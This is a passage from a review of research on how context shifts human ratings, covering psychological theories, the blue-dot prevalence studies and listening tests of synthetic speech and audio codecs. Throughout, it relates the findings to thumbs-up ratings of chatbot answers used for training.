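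On average, the answer of quality 6 has a value of 0.78 in the weak stream and 0.33 in the strong one. Individual judgments will vary because people recall different samples. Suppose a rater recalls three answers at random from the other nine, with repeats possible, and gives a thumbs-up if the present answer beats at least two of them. The answer of quality 6 then gets a thumbs-up 87 percent of the time in the weak stream and 26 percent in the strong one. The randomness in this model comes from memory, so even a rater who perceived the quality of every answer perfectly would be inconsistent.

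In its original form, the theory predicts no change when the worst answers improve without overtaking anything. For example, raising all the answers below 5 to 5 leaves the answer of quality 6 ahead of the same seven answers. Birnbaum and Rouvere note that later versions use theories of memory to explain some apparent range effects, but don't specify what should happen when an experimenter moves the endpoints.

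### Standards that follow recent judgments

In the theories so far, the order of the items matters only because it affects each item's weight in memory. Treisman and Williams (1984) take order as their starting point in *A Theory of Criterion Setting With an Application to Sequential Dependencies*. They study the criterion, the point on an internal scale at which a person switches from "no" to "yes". For a thumbs rating, the criterion is c. A long-term process sets its starting value, and two short-term processes adjust it after each item.

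One short-term process tracks changes in the world. Someone who has just detected a faint signal has some reason to think signals are currently common, so the criterion drops and another "yes" becomes more likely. The other process keeps the responses informative by moving the criterion toward the recent items. If every item fell above the criterion, the person would say "yes" every time, and the responses wouldn't show which items were stronger. For someone rating a chatbot, the tracking process would produce assimilation, with each thumbs-up making the next one more likely. The second process would produce contrast, because a run of good answers would raise the criterion.

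Treisman and Williams give the adjustments a simple form. Each response leaves a separate trace of size Δ, which shrinks by δ with every further item until it disappears. For the tracking process, the criterion at any moment is

c = c₀ − (traces of past "yes" responses) + (traces of past "no" responses)

where c₀ is the long-term starting value. They fitted this formula to an older experiment in which ten people reported whether they had seen a faint flash, without knowing that its brightness never changed. The fit put Δ at 0.276 and δ at 0.068, in standard deviations of the noise. After three "yes" responses, the remaining traces are 0.208, 0.140 and 0.072, which together lower the criterion by 0.42. With these values, the chance of another "yes" is about 68 percent after three in a row and about 35 percent after three "no" responses, for an identical flash. A single response has almost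 no influence after four further trials.

Treisman and Williams review studies in which people judged the loudness of tones. When people learned the right answer each time, their ratings leaned toward the previous tone (assimilation) and away from those two to five places back (contrast). Without feedback, assimilation reached back two tones and contrast nearly vanished. Chatbot users never learn whether a thumb was "correct", so the studies without feedback match their situation more closely. In tasks with only two tones, a "loud" response made another "loud" response more likely, whereas a loud tone made it less likely. Similarly, giving a good answer a thumbs-up could make another thumbs-up more likely, while the answer's quality could make it less likely.

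These findings may not apply to chatbots. The flashes and tones were a few seconds apart and hard to tell from one another, while a person may spend minutes on an answer with obvious faults. One study in the review also found that the effect did not carry over between hearing and sight when the two alternated. Similarly, a superb poem may have little influence on how someone rates the next piece of code.

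### Expectation as the reference point

In 2006, the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed a theory that keeps the gains and losses of prospect theory but uses a person's recent expectations as the reference point. An outcome's total value is its ordinary value plus a gain or loss relative to those expectations. Someone who was unsure what to expect compares the outcome with each possibility, weighted by its probability.

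Suppose losses count twice as much as gains, and two users each receive an answer of quality 6. The first was certain of a 6, so they feel neither gain nor loss. The second uses an erratic chatbot and expected a 4 or an 8 with equal probability. For them, the answer is a gain of 2 compared with the 4 and a loss of 2 compared with the 8. The loss counts as 4, so the average is a net loss of 1. Both users expected a 6 on average, so an adaptation level of 6 would predict the same judgment from both, but here the second user judges the answer less favorably.

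Kőszegi and Rabin assume that people's beliefs match the outcomes they face. Under this assumption, users who fully foresee an improvement should feel no gain from it, even on the first day. If users instead compared answers with ones they remembered, they would feel a gain until their standard caught up. Even when fully foreseen, the better answers would still be more valuable in themselves. Whether approval rose would depend on whether people give a thumbs-up for how good an answer is or for how pleasantly it surprises them.

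Contrast is not the only possibility once expectations come in. In 1980 the marketing researcher Richard Oliver proposed that customer satisfaction depends on the expectation and, separately, on how far the product exceeded or fell short of it. In the simplest linear form, with E for the expected quality and P for the perceived quality,

satisfaction = aE + b(P − E)

Raising the expectation by one unit changes satisfaction by a − b. People who expected more are less satisfied with the same answer if b is larger (contrast) and more satisfied if a is larger (assimilation). Expectation may also affect P, since a reader who trusts a chatbot might judge a confusing paragraph more leniently. An announcement that a new AI model is excellent could therefore raise or lower its ratings, and predicting which requires estimates of a and b.

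### Where the predictions differ

The weak and strong streams could not distinguish between the theories, but some other streams can. The table shows the predicted rating of an answer of quality 6 in four context sets. The number under adaptation level is the average of the set. For the other two theories, the number is the judgment, and a judgment above 0.5 means a thumbs-up.

| Context set | Adaptation level | Range-frequency | Decision by sampling |
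|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly weak | 4.4, up | 0.67, up | 0.78, up |
| Mostly strong | 6.6, down | 0.44, down | 0.33, down |
| Weak, with all answers below 5 raised to 5 | 5.9, up | 0.49, down | 0.78, up |
| 1, 1, 1, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 10 | 5.4, up | 0.44, down | 0.33, down |

The last set represents a chatbot that is usually decent but sometimes fails badly. Its failures pull the average below 6, so adaptation-level theory predicts a thumbs-up for an answer of 6. But most of its answers are better than that, so a 6 ranks low among them.

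Birnbaum and Rouvere built the same conflict between rank and average into lists of salaries. A salary of $46,000 ranked ninth from the bottom of 22 in one list and fourteenth in another, which had a higher average. People were happier with the salary in the second list. In a separate test, changing the highest and lowest salaries changed the ratings of salaries whose ranks stayed the same, which the original form of decision by sampling does not allow. Of the six theories they compared, only range-frequency theory fitted both results.

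Range-frequency theory is harder to distinguish from criterion setting. In *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, Mühlbauer changed how often people saw blue items and found that either theory could predict how far and how quickly the boundary of "blue" moved.

How fast a standard should change after an upgrade depends on how old and new experience combine. Birnbaum and Rouvere tried a simple rule in which an item's percentile rank is a weighted average of its rank among remembered items and its rank among new ones. The rule fitted fairly well, though they consider two contexts too few for a firm conclusion. When a long-time user of the weak stream switches to the strong one, the answer of quality 6 at first has an F of 0.78, which falls toward 0.33 as new answers replace old ones in memory. With equal weights on range and rank, the user stops giving that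 answer a thumbs-up once old answers make up less than a quarter of the context. Under Treisman and Williams's short-term processes alone, the change would take only a few ratings.

Long experience can also outweigh the effect of a short session. In the salary study, 34 of 325 participants gave every salary the lowest rating, and 14 gave every salary the highest. Some in the first group commented that nobody could live on so little, and some in the second that all the sums were unbelievably high. Among full-time workers, higher earners were less satisfied with the same hypothetical salaries. The study did not assign incomes at random, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison of lists, but a lasting residual context would produce this pattern.

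Researchers also disagree about whether context changes the impression an item makes or only the rating people give it. In the threshold model, the first is a change in u and the second is a change in c. Mellers and Birnbaum (1983), in *Contextual Effects in Social Judgment*, asked people to rate hypothetical students from two exam scores. The same pair of scores earned a higher rating when most other students had done badly. But the underlying impressions, which they estimated from how people combined the two scores, were almost identical in both contexts, so only the step from impression to rating had changed.

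If that holds generally, recent experience should affect single ratings more than choices. Forsgren, Frimanson and Juslin found no effect on choices in *A Preregistered Falsification Test of the Decision by Sampling Model*. Their 728 participants each made 60 choices, involving mostly small sums for one group and mostly large sums for the other. Afterwards, the two groups took the riskier of two options about equally often. The researchers take this as evidence against decision by sampling, at least for such choices, and note that earlier work attributed similar effects on ratings to how people use the scale. They also acknowledge that people may sample only from long-term memory, in which case 60 recent choices would make no difference.

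Evidence is mixed on whether the mix of items people see changes their impressions themselves. Corter (1987), in *Similarity, Confusability, and the Density Hypothesis*, varied how closely packed the items were and found no effect in three experiments on perceived similarity and two on how often people confused the items. But Mühlbauer found that perceived similarity between colours changed when 90 percent of the items came from one category, even though participants never had to name a category. If the same is true of chatbot answers, two people who have seen different mixes of answers could disagree about a pair even when they read them side by side.

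## Laboratory experiments that change what raters have seen

To test whether a rater's standard changes, experimenters show two groups the same item but vary the other items each group sees. If they assign people to the groups at random and the groups still rate the shared item differently, the other items must have caused the difference.

The effect appears even with plain numbers. In a 1974 experiment, which was a model for the salary study by Birnbaum and Rouvere, Birnbaum asked people to judge how large numerals between 108 and 992 were. He used nine sets of numerals, each spread differently over that range. People know how large 500 is without seeing other numbers, yet their ratings of the same numeral differed markedly between sets, and the differences fitted range-frequency theory.

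The salary study shows that context can do more than make people stricter or more lenient. The first list had extra salaries between $40,000 and $42,000 and between $46,000 and $50,000. The second had them between $42,000 and $46,000 and above $50,000. People were more satisfied with $42,000 and $50,000 in the first list, but more satisfied with $46,000 in the second. If context had only raised or lowered a single standard, all three salaries would have pleased people more in the same list. In the separate test of lists with different endpoints (607 participants), satisfaction rose most steeply with salary in the list with the narrowest range.

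The differences in both experiments were smaller than expected from the lists alone, probably because participants also had other salaries in mind. These results also exclude 104 people from the first experiment, including those who gave every salary the same rating, so the average effect among all participants was probably even weaker.

### Thumbs, seven-point scales and lines

Context affected ratings less as the number of categories rose from 2 to 100 in a 1986 study by Parducci and Wedell, according to *Contextual and sequential effects on judgments of sweetness intensity* (Schifferstein and Frijters, 1992). The effect was therefore largest with two categories, the number a thumbs rating offers. Parducci attributed the frequency effect to raters' habit of spreading responses evenly over the scale. With two categories, an even spread would mean about as many thumbs-down as thumbs-up, however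 good the answers are.

If adding more categories to a rating scale always helped, a continuous line should help most. Schifferstein and Frijters tested this with 24 students and five sugar solutions, each twice as strong as the one before. In every 25 servings, one group got the weakest solution 11 times and the strongest once, while the other group got the weakest once and the strongest 11 times. Each student tasted 50 servings, rating 25 on a seven-point scale and 25 by marking a 150-millimetre line.

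Context affected ratings on the line as much as it affected ratings on the seven-point scale. On the line, the group that mostly tasted weak solutions placed a concentration of 0.21 moles per litre at the midpoint, while the group that mostly tasted strong ones placed 0.49 there. In a separate experiment, 30 people tasted all five solutions equally often and placed 0.29 at the midpoint. If the midpoint were the boundary between thumbs-down and thumbs-up, the concentration needed for a thumbs-up would be more than twice as high for the group that mostly tasted strong solutions as for the group that mostly tasted weak ones.

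This happened even though the researchers had fixed the ends of both scales. Everyone tasted plain water and a very sweet solution at the start and again halfway through, and the instructions defined these as the minimum and maximum. Showing annotators a terrible answer and an excellent one may therefore not be enough to keep their standards from shifting.

Schifferstein and Frijters suggest that people may mentally divide a line into a handful of steps. When Parducci and Wedell let people use whatever categories they liked, they used an average of five or seven, depending on the instructions. If people treat a line this way, a slider would give no more protection than a seven-point scale as a replacement for thumbs.

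An older, unpublished experiment by Anderson and Leon found that context had no effect on people's line-scale ratings of the seriousness of crimes and the likableness of vegetables. Schifferstein and Frijters think its participants judged too few items (four) to form a new frame of reference.

On the seven-point scale, ratings of very weak and very strong solutions changed less than ratings of middling ones. If chatbot ratings behave similarly, context will mostly affect the ratings of mediocre answers, where a modest change in approval can reverse the direction of a KTO update.

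### Blue dots and unethical experiments

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies that are the closest laboratory match to a thumbs rating. Participants saw one item at a time and pressed one of two keys, such as "blue" or "not blue". Partway through, the researchers changed how often one kind of item appeared.

| Study | Participants | Judgments each | What changed | Result |
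|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 1,000 dots | Blue dots became rare | More dots called blue |
| 2 | 39 | 1,000 dots | The same, with a warning | More dots called blue |
| 3 | 91 | 800 dots | The same, with instructions or a prize for consistency | More dots called blue |
| 4 | 37 | 800 dots | Blue dots became rare, gradually or suddenly | More dots called blue |
| 5 | 22 | 1,000 dots | Blue dots became common | Fewer dots called blue |
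| 6 | 48 | 800 faces | Threatening faces became rare | More faces called threatening |
| 7 | 84 | 240 research proposals | Unethical proposals became rare | More proposals rejected |

In the first study, people classified dots as blue or not blue. Each dot appeared for half a second, in a colour somewhere between very purple and very blue. For the first 200 trials, half of the dots came from the bluer half of the spectrum. This share then stayed the same for one group and fell in steps for the other, to 40, 28 and 16 percent, and then to 6 percent from trial 351 onward. In the last 200 trials, the stable group classified each colour much as it had in the first 200, but the other group called some dots blue that it had earlier called not blue. This change was in the middle of the spectrum, and people still agreed about very blue and very purple dots.

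This is a contrast effect, because an in-between dot is bluer than its neighbours when most dots are purple. It is also largely a frequency effect, since a few very blue dots still appeared and the range hardly changed. Range-frequency theory, with equal weights on range and rank, predicts that the boundary between purple and blue starts in the middle of the spectrum. By the end, it should be about 35 percent of the way from the purple end if only the latest dots count, or 38 percent if all 1,000 count equally. These figures are calculated from the theory, not measured. An adaptation level would move in the same direction.

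For a chatbot, the equivalent of a blue dot is a bad answer. If a developer removed most of the bad answers, the dot result suggests that users would start giving a thumbs-down to middling answers they had previously accepted.

The follow-up studies tested whether people can resist the shift. In the second, the researchers told participants in advance that blue dots would become less common, and the shift still occurred. This makes it less likely that participants kept pressing "blue" half of the time because they believed that half of the dots were always blue.

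In the third study, some participants were also told to respond the same way if they saw a dot again later. Others were told this and offered a $10 bonus if they were among the five most consistent people. The shift, measured as a regression coefficient for the difference from the stable group, was 22.0 with no instruction, 27.8 with the instruction alone and 15.3 with the instruction and the bonus. The instruction and bonus together reduced the shift by roughly a third on this measure, while the instruction alone did not reduce it. An annotation guide that asks raters to keep the same standard all day may have as little effect.

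In the fourth study, the share of blue dots dropped abruptly from 50 to 6 percent at trial 201 for some participants, and their shift in judgment did not differ significantly from that of people who saw a gradual decline. In the fifth study, the share rose from 6 to 50 percent, and people became less willing to call a dot blue. The boundary can therefore move either way, so the results can't be due to people becoming more inclined to press "blue" as they got tired.

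In the seventh study, participants acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected written proposals, about 25 words long on average, for experiments. In one ambiguous proposal, the experimenters would give people a plant that causes itching but present it as a remedy for itching. At first, a third of the proposals were unethical. That share stayed stable for one group and fell to about 4 percent by trial 169 for the other. The group that saw fewer unethical proposals rejected more of the ambiguous ones in the last 48 trials than in the first 48, while the stable group did not.

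If rejection counts as a thumbs-down, these participants became stricter as the proposals improved on average. The effect doesn't depend on half-second glimpses, because each proposal stayed on the screen until the participant decided. The comparison is a little less exact than with dots, because colour can be measured directly, while the researchers had to use an earlier group's average scores to establish which proposals were equally ethical.

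The first five studies repeat the basic result with different participants, but they come from one team, and all seven studies used Harvard students. Mühlbauer's separate work on colour categories also found that the boundary of "blue" moved when blue items became more or less frequent. The evidence is therefore stronger for simple colours than for written material, where it rests on the 84 people in the last study.

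### How quickly a standard forms

People seem to settle on a way of using a scale after very few items. In *Early impressions count*, Zhang, Kemp and Grace (2026) asked 27 people to sort numbers into five bins, from smallest to largest. The numbers came one at a time, in nine batches of 30. The range differed between batches (for example, 0 to 40 or 0 to 1,000), and nobody knew it in advance. Another 26 people did the same with segments of a circle. In both experiments, the average item in each bin after 5 or 10 placements was generally close to the average after 30.

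The researchers also checked whether individuals kept to their early pattern. For numbers, the correlation between the count in a bin after five placements and the count after 30 ranged from 0.38 to 0.62, depending on the bin. For circle segments, it ranged from 0.62 to 0.76.

The first five placements are part of the 30, though, and that overlap alone would produce a correlation of about 0.41 if each placement were independent of the others. Some of the correlations for numbers are no higher than this, so they are weak evidence that early habits last. The results for circle segments are better evidence. Unlike chatbot users, participants could also see a display of the running average and count for each bin, which probably made it easier to be consistent.

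Many participants saved bins for later numbers. At least one of the five bins was still empty after five numbers in 234 of 243 batches, and after ten numbers in 137. People rating on a five-point scale can likewise save the 5 for something better than they have seen so far. A rater who can only give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down would have to withhold approval altogether to do the same.

Schifferstein and Frijters cite similar results from ordinary rating tasks. In two studies, average ratings stabilized after 10 to 12 items, and Parducci and Wedell found a similar pattern in the first 10 ratings as in the next 50. A 1989 study by Haubensak suggests that these early items also have a lasting effect. He changed the range of the items after 16 trials. Ratings shifted in response, but the influence of the first 16 trials was still noticeable 160 trials later.

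Haubensak's result is compatible with the blue-dot experiment. Levari and colleagues showed that standards keep moving after hundreds of trials, but they did not show that people forget their first 200 dots. A standard may form quickly and then change only partly. If so, someone who starts using a chatbot during a week when its answers are poor could remain easier to please for some time afterwards.

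However, most people who try a new chatbot have used another one. In that respect, they are more like the salary participants than like people sorting unfamiliar numbers. Birnbaum and Rouvere used range-frequency theory to estimate the range of salaries that full-time workers had in mind. The range was about $27,000 to $58,000 for those earning less than $40,000, and about $39,000 to $69,000 for those earning $85,000 or more. They warn against relying on these endpoints outside the range of salaries they tested. Even so, a short list of salaries clearly did not replace what people already knew.

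### The influence of the last item

A rating depends on both the whole set of items and the item rated just before. To separate these two influences, Schifferstein and Frijters analysed the ratings of the 30 people who tasted each sugar solution equally often. Because the order was random, a given solution sometimes followed a weak one and sometimes a strong one.

The previous solution pushed the next rating away, and the previous rating pulled it closer. In a regression that looked one step back,

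next rating ≈ 1.06 × usual rating of the present solution + 0.36 × previous rating − 0.43 × usual rating of the previous solution

If the previous solution is one that people usually rate 20 millimetres higher on the line, that alone lowers the next rating by 8.6 millimetres. But the rater will normally also have rated that solution about 20 millimetres higher, which raises the next rating by 7.2 millimetres. The two effects nearly cancel, leaving a contrast effect that lowers the next rating by 1.4 millimetres on a 150-millimetre line.

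The cancellation fails when someone gives an unusual rating. If a person rates a solution 20 millimetres above its usual rating, only the pull of the previous rating changes, and the next rating rises by 7.2 millimetres. Raters therefore go through lenient and strict spells unrelated to the items. An annotator who scores one answer too generously would tend to score the next few generously as well.

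Whether contrast or assimilation is stronger depends on the material. In a 1977 study of loudness, the corresponding figures were 0.38 for the previous rating and −0.19 for the previous tone, so a loud tone tended to raise the next rating. Schifferstein and Frijters regard net contrast as typical of taste, but they cite one study in which people rating foods showed contrast and another in which people rating the quality of water samples did not.

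These effects are small compared with those of the whole set. The current solution accounted for 95.7 percent of the variation in ratings, and the previous solution and rating together added less than one percentage point. The researchers conclude that the two kinds of effect are only indirectly related. The two also seem to depend differently on the number of rating categories. More categories reduce the effect of the whole set, but in older work on loudness they increased the effect of the previous item.

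A paid annotator who scores hundreds of answers in a row can be influenced by both the previous rating and the answers they have already read. The previous rating probably matters much less for ordinary users, who rate so rarely that their last rating is usually many messages back. They still read the answers in between, so those answers can affect their standard.

### Perception or use of the scale

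Levari and colleagues write that purple dots began to look blue. But their participants judged one dot at a time, so the key presses would be the same whether the dots looked bluer or people drew the line between blue and purple in a different place. Only a change in where people draw the line would cancel out in a paired comparison.

One way to tell whether context changes people's impressions or only their ratings is to have them compare two items. If context changes impressions, it should also change how far apart the items seem. Mellers and Birnbaum used this approach in *Loci of Contextual Effects* (1982). According to Schifferstein and Frijters, they found that context altered ratings of single items but not the values they derived from judgments of differences and ratios between items. The results for the nine sets of numerals support the same view. Birnbaum and Rouvere explain that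 one underlying scale of size accounted for the ratings in all nine. That scale also agreed with one derived from a separate experiment, in which people judged differences and ratios between pairs of numbers.

These findings are encouraging for paired comparisons, but they come mainly from items that vary in only one way. The results differ when people judge a mixture of two kinds of item. In an experiment by Marks and Warner, people rated the loudness of tones at two pitches, and the researchers varied how loud the tones at each pitch were. When the pitches were close, these changes had no effect on which low tone matched which high tone in loudness, but they began to affect the matches as the pitches moved further apart.

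Ratings alone can't prove that the impressions changed in such cases, because people might use the scale differently for each pitch. Schneider and Parker therefore asked people which of two pairs of tones differed more in loudness. The values the researchers calculated from these comparisons also depended on the range of tones at each pitch. In an experiment that mixed two senses, Mellers and Birnbaum likewise found that context changed the underlying values.

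One answer to a prompt may be accurate but cold, and another warm but slightly wrong. If recent experience has made a person more sensitive to differences in accuracy than in warmth, it could change which answer they prefer, even when they see both together. The tone experiments make this plausible but don't show that it happens with text.

People who rate a salary lower may actually feel worse about it. Birnbaum and Rouvere assume that a salary has a stable underlying value and that context affects how people judge it. Their results fit this assumption. When they plotted ratings of the same salaries from the lists with the lowest and highest endpoints against each other, the points fell close to a straight line, as expected if the endpoints only stretch or compress judgments. But participants only rated the salaries and didn't choose between them. A person might feel worse about $46,000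 after seeing the list and still prefer it to $44,000.

The same could be true of a user who is used to excellent answers. A thumbs-down would then correctly record the user's disappointment, and would be an error only if the developer treated it as a measure of the answer's quality.

### From dots to chatbot answers

Most of these experiments used items that vary in one respect, such as colour, sweetness or amount of money. An AI answer can be accurate, long, rude and well organised at once, and raters may disagree about which of these matters most. The research proposals are the items most like AI answers, but Levari and colleagues selected the ones on which their earlier raters agreed most. Synthetic speech is another intermediate case, since a voice can be clear and still sound unnatural.

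Raters' disagreement about which qualities matter in an answer could hide a shift in standards or look like one. If a chatbot becomes more accurate and wordier, a user who starts giving more thumbs-down to middling answers may have become stricter about accuracy or may have lost patience with long answers. An experimenter using coloured dots can rule out the second explanation by holding the colour fixed, but to hold the quality of answers fixed, they must show the same text to people who have seen different things beforehand.

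Chatbot answers also respond to different kinds of prompts, and people may keep a separate standard for each kind. Schifferstein and Frijters review experiments in which people judged two types of item in one session while the experimenter varied the mix of items within each type. Ratings of circles did not depend on the sizes of the squares, and ratings of the saltiness of tomato juice did not depend on the sweetness of cherry drinks. But ratings of papaya and apricot drinks did affect one another, apparently because the drinks were similar enough to share a context.

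We can't tell from these results which prompts are as similar to each other as papaya and apricot. Reading several good sonnets might raise someone's standard for limericks but not for tax advice. If so, users of a chatbot that improved only at poetry would become stricter only on poetry prompts, and averaging each user's standard across all prompts would hide the change.

Participants in an experiment must also respond to every item, whereas chatbot users can leave an answer unrated. Someone whose standard has risen may stop giving middling answers a thumbs-up without going as far as a thumbs-down. A dataset of explicit thumbs would then contain fewer ratings of such answers. If the developer counts every unmarked answer as a negative example, as Meta's researchers did with hearts, training treats the missing thumbs-up as disapproval.

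## Rating tests of machine-made speech and text

Listeners who rate synthesized speech do much the same thing as people who score chatbot answers. In the standard test, they hear clips one at a time and rate each from 1 to 5. The average of a system's ratings is its mean opinion score. Researchers can play the same recording to new listeners alongside better or worse voices and see whether its score changes.

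### Removing the weaker voices

Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, began with ratings of 187 systems from more than a decade of speech synthesis, including some recordings of human speech. Every listener in the original test had heard all 187. Cooper and Yamagishi kept the higher-rated half, then halved the set three more times until 11 systems remained. They recruited different listeners for each test, and each person rated about 180 clips on a scale from "very bad" to "very good".

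| Systems in the test | Listeners | Ratings per system | Largest drop from original score | Significant differences among the top 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (original) | 304 | 304 | – | 2 |
| 93 | 64 | 128 | 1.05 | 11 |
| 46 | 64 | 256 | 1.11 | 17 |
| 23 | 48 | 384 | 0.89 | 25 |
| 11 | 24 | 384 | 1.28 | 25 |

Listeners who heard only the top 11 systems gave many 1s, although nobody in the original test had given a 1 to any clip from those systems. The system that lost 1.28 points, which ranked last of the 11, was an entry from the 2011 Blizzard Challenge, a regular competition between speech synthesizers. Scores for systems near the top of each set hardly changed. The largest gain was 0.15 points, for a professional audiobook reader.

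Range-frequency theory predicts this pattern. Removing weaker voices leaves the best voice at the top of both the range and the ranking, but a voice that beat most of the 187 can become the worst of 11. The drop should have been larger, though, if listeners had judged only by the voices in the test. Each of the top 11 outranked at least 94 percent of the other systems in the original test. With equal weights on range and rank, falling from there to last place would lower a voice's rating by about 1.9 points on a five-point scale through rank alone, and the narrower range would lower it further. The smaller actual drop suggests that listeners also had voices from outside the test in mind, as participants in the salary study had other salaries in mind.

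Cooper and Yamagishi reach a similar conclusion from the overall spread of ratings. Listeners who heard only good systems still chose high scores more often than low ones, so they seem to have kept some sense of absolute quality. But range-frequency theory also predicts an average above the middle of the scale when most of a set lies near the top of its range. This may explain part of the result, because five of the last 11 systems were human speech.

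The original and new listeners were different people who took part at different times, so the new groups may have been stricter. That would explain a general drop, but not why the weakest systems in each set lost the most and the best lost almost nothing. Luck may also have contributed, since a system that got into the top 11 partly by luck should score lower when tested again. But each original score was based on 304 ratings, so luck would normally account for about a tenth of a point. Cooper and Yamagishi do suspect, though, that the original rank of the 2011 entry was unreliable.

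Listeners who heard the smaller sets rated more harshly, but they also distinguished better between the top systems. In the original test, only 2 of the 55 pairs among the top 11 systems differed significantly. In the test with 93 systems, 11 pairs did, even though each system received fewer than half as many ratings. A narrower range had the same effect in the experiment with squares. Users of a chatbot with no bad answers might likewise give fewer thumbs-up but reveal more about which answers are best.

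The order of the top 11 also changed. The correlation between their original and new scores fell from 0.85 in the test with 93 systems to 0.42 in the test with 11. But the only two pairs of systems that had originally differed significantly kept their order.

### Adding better voices

In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) changed the set in the other direction. They had people rate the best example of each older type of synthesis from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge together with four modern systems. The older systems scored a full point lower than they had in 2013. According to Cooper and Yamagishi, the older systems stayed in the same order, but one difference between them was no longer significant. Raters seem to have scored the older systems closer together, at the lower end of the scale, because the modern voices were better.

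A one-point drop in the average rating could reverse the effect of the ratings in training. Suppose a system's ratings have a standard deviation of 1, and a developer counts a 4 or 5 as a thumbs-up. If the average falls from 4 to 3, approval falls from about 69 percent to 31 percent. KTO with equal weights would then make the same clip less probable instead of more probable.

The re-run took place about nine years after the original challenge. Its listeners heard better voices during the test than the first group did, and they had also had years to get used to better synthetic speech in daily life. Lechler and Balić (2025), in *MUSHRA-1S*, cite the study as evidence that expectations rise with exposure to the latest systems. The better voices in the test could equally explain the result on their own. Playing only the 2013 systems to present-day listeners would help separate the two explanations.

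The same researchers later ran four experiments that repeated and extended the 2013 challenge, and found that the test itself has some effect. Scores depended on whether better and worse systems were present, according to *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, an announcement from ADAPT, the research centre to which two of them belong.

Published scores for Tacotron 2, a well-known speech synthesizer, show how this could mislead people over time. Its developers reported 4.53 in 2018, and other researchers reported 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. Cooper and Yamagishi, who collected these figures, warn that the decline alone proves nothing, because the tests used different listeners, sentences and versions of the system. They suggest that researchers may be unintentionally narrowing the range by comparing each new system with the best recent ones.

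Speech researchers now advise against comparing scores from separate tests. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) recommends that anyone comparing a new synthesizer with a rival include the rival in the same listening test rather than quote its published score. A chatbot developer who pools last year's thumbs-up ratings with this year's goes against this advice.

The problem also affects programs that learn to predict listeners' scores, the speech equivalent of reward models. Cooper (2025), in *Progress and Challenges in DNN-based Objective Quality Assessment of Synthesized Speech*, explains that developers can't simply merge ratings from separate tests to get more training data, which is why all 187 systems were rated together. Some developers instead turn the scores into preferences between clips, in one case using only pairs that the same listener rated. Cooper reports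 that training on preferences made the predictions more robust to changes in range and let developers combine several datasets.

### Fixed anchors

A test can also include fixed examples of good and bad quality. In a MUSHRA test, a common format for judging audio, listeners compare several versions of the same clip and rate each from 0 to 100. The versions always include the undamaged original (the reference) and at least one deliberately poor version (the anchor). If these fixed examples were enough to keep listeners' standards constant, the rating of any one version wouldn't depend on which others were in the test.

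Cooper and Yamagishi describe an experiment in which Sławomir Zieliński and colleagues kept the anchors the same and varied the other clips. Scores still changed with the number of good and poor clips in the test. Fixed endpoints did not prevent the shift in the sugar experiment either.

*Exploring stimulus spacing bias in MUSHRA listening tests* (Balyka and Zielinski, 2025) examined whether verbal labels on a scale distort ratings, since people may not hear equal steps between words such as "fair" and "good". More than 120 untrained listeners rated audio from two sets in which quality was very unevenly spread, some using a scale with labels and others a scale without them. The uneven spread of quality distorted the scale more than the labels did, so removing the labels would not fix the larger problem.

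Lechler and Balić tried to keep rival systems from influencing the scores by testing only one at a time. Their listeners rated codecs, programs that compress speech for transmission, and heard each one with only the reference and the anchor. In a first test of three codecs, the scores were within 3.4 points of those from an ordinary MUSHRA test. But the researchers had adjusted the new scores so that those for the anchor and reference matched the ordinary test, which made some agreement inevitable. They also treated the ordinary test's scores as correct, although those depend on context too. The results therefore support the new test as a cheaper substitute, but they are weak evidence that it removes the effect of context.

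When Lechler and Balić replaced a poor anchor with a better one, the codecs' scores fell, probably because the codecs no longer sounded so much better than the anchor. Using the same anchor might keep ratings comparable between tests, but the level of the scores still depends on which anchor the researchers chose.

The anchor even affected which of two codecs scored higher. With the poor anchor, listeners who heard one codec at a time gave Stablecodec lower scores than ESC, while listeners who heard them side by side did not. This disagreement remained after Lechler and Balić collected more side-by-side ratings and repeated the separate tests. With the better anchor, Stablecodec scored higher than ESC in both kinds of test. Lechler and Balić suspect that the particular distortions in the poor anchor caused the disagreement, but it also appeared in ordinary 1-to-5 ratings, and they could not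 explain why.

If only the listeners' standard had changed, the ratings of both codecs should have risen or fallen together. The reversal looks more like a change in which faults listeners noticed. *Peering Through Preferences* offers a similar explanation for why scores given to chatbot answers one at a time often disagreed with side-by-side judgments. Some of that disagreement may be ordinary inconsistency, especially when the answers were nearly equal in quality.

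### What listeners have been told

Instructions can create expectations before anyone hears a clip. *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (2025), a study of audio quality with 42 participants, used the same recordings, muffled by removing the higher frequencies, in two roles. Sometimes they served as anchors alongside other kinds of distortion, and sometimes listeners compared them with clips that were more or less muffled. One group of listeners rated them substantially lower when they were anchors.

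The researchers attribute this to the group's training, which had explicitly mentioned "anchors", the deliberately bad clips in the test. Listeners who know about these clips may look for them and mark them down when they recognize them. People in this group had experience detecting audio faults but not taking MUSHRA tests.

This is the kind of expectation that comes from being told something, but the evidence is indirect. The clips also appeared alongside different clips in the two roles, and the groups differed in age and experience. A better-controlled experiment would play identical sets to two randomly chosen groups and mention anchors to only one group.

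Cooper and Yamagishi told listeners that every voice was computer-generated, although five of the last 11 were human, and this may also have affected the ratings. Someone who expects a machine may hear an odd pause as a technical fault and mark it down, or may be impressed that a machine sounds so natural. Since every listener read the same instruction, the ratings can't show which happened, if either did.

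A company that calls its new chatbot a major advance is similarly telling users what to expect. Under Oliver's account of satisfaction, such a claim could raise or lower ratings. The audio study suggests assimilation, where ratings move towards expectations, because the listeners expected bad clips and gave lower ratings.

### Translations from the same document

With text, researchers have found a shift in the opposite direction from the speech tests. The Conference on Machine Translation runs a yearly evaluation in which annotators score translated sentences from 0 to 100. Since 2019, many annotators have read the sentences in order, as parts of a document. To check that annotators are paying attention, the organizers repeat some documents with damaged sentences. They replace a run of words in a translation with words from an unrelated one, so the sentence looks fluent at a glance but makes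 no sense.

In some tests of machine translation, the same annotator scores a normal document and a version of it with some sentences damaged. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, realized that they could compare the annotator's two scores for a sentence that was the same in both versions. Sentences before the first damaged one served as a control.

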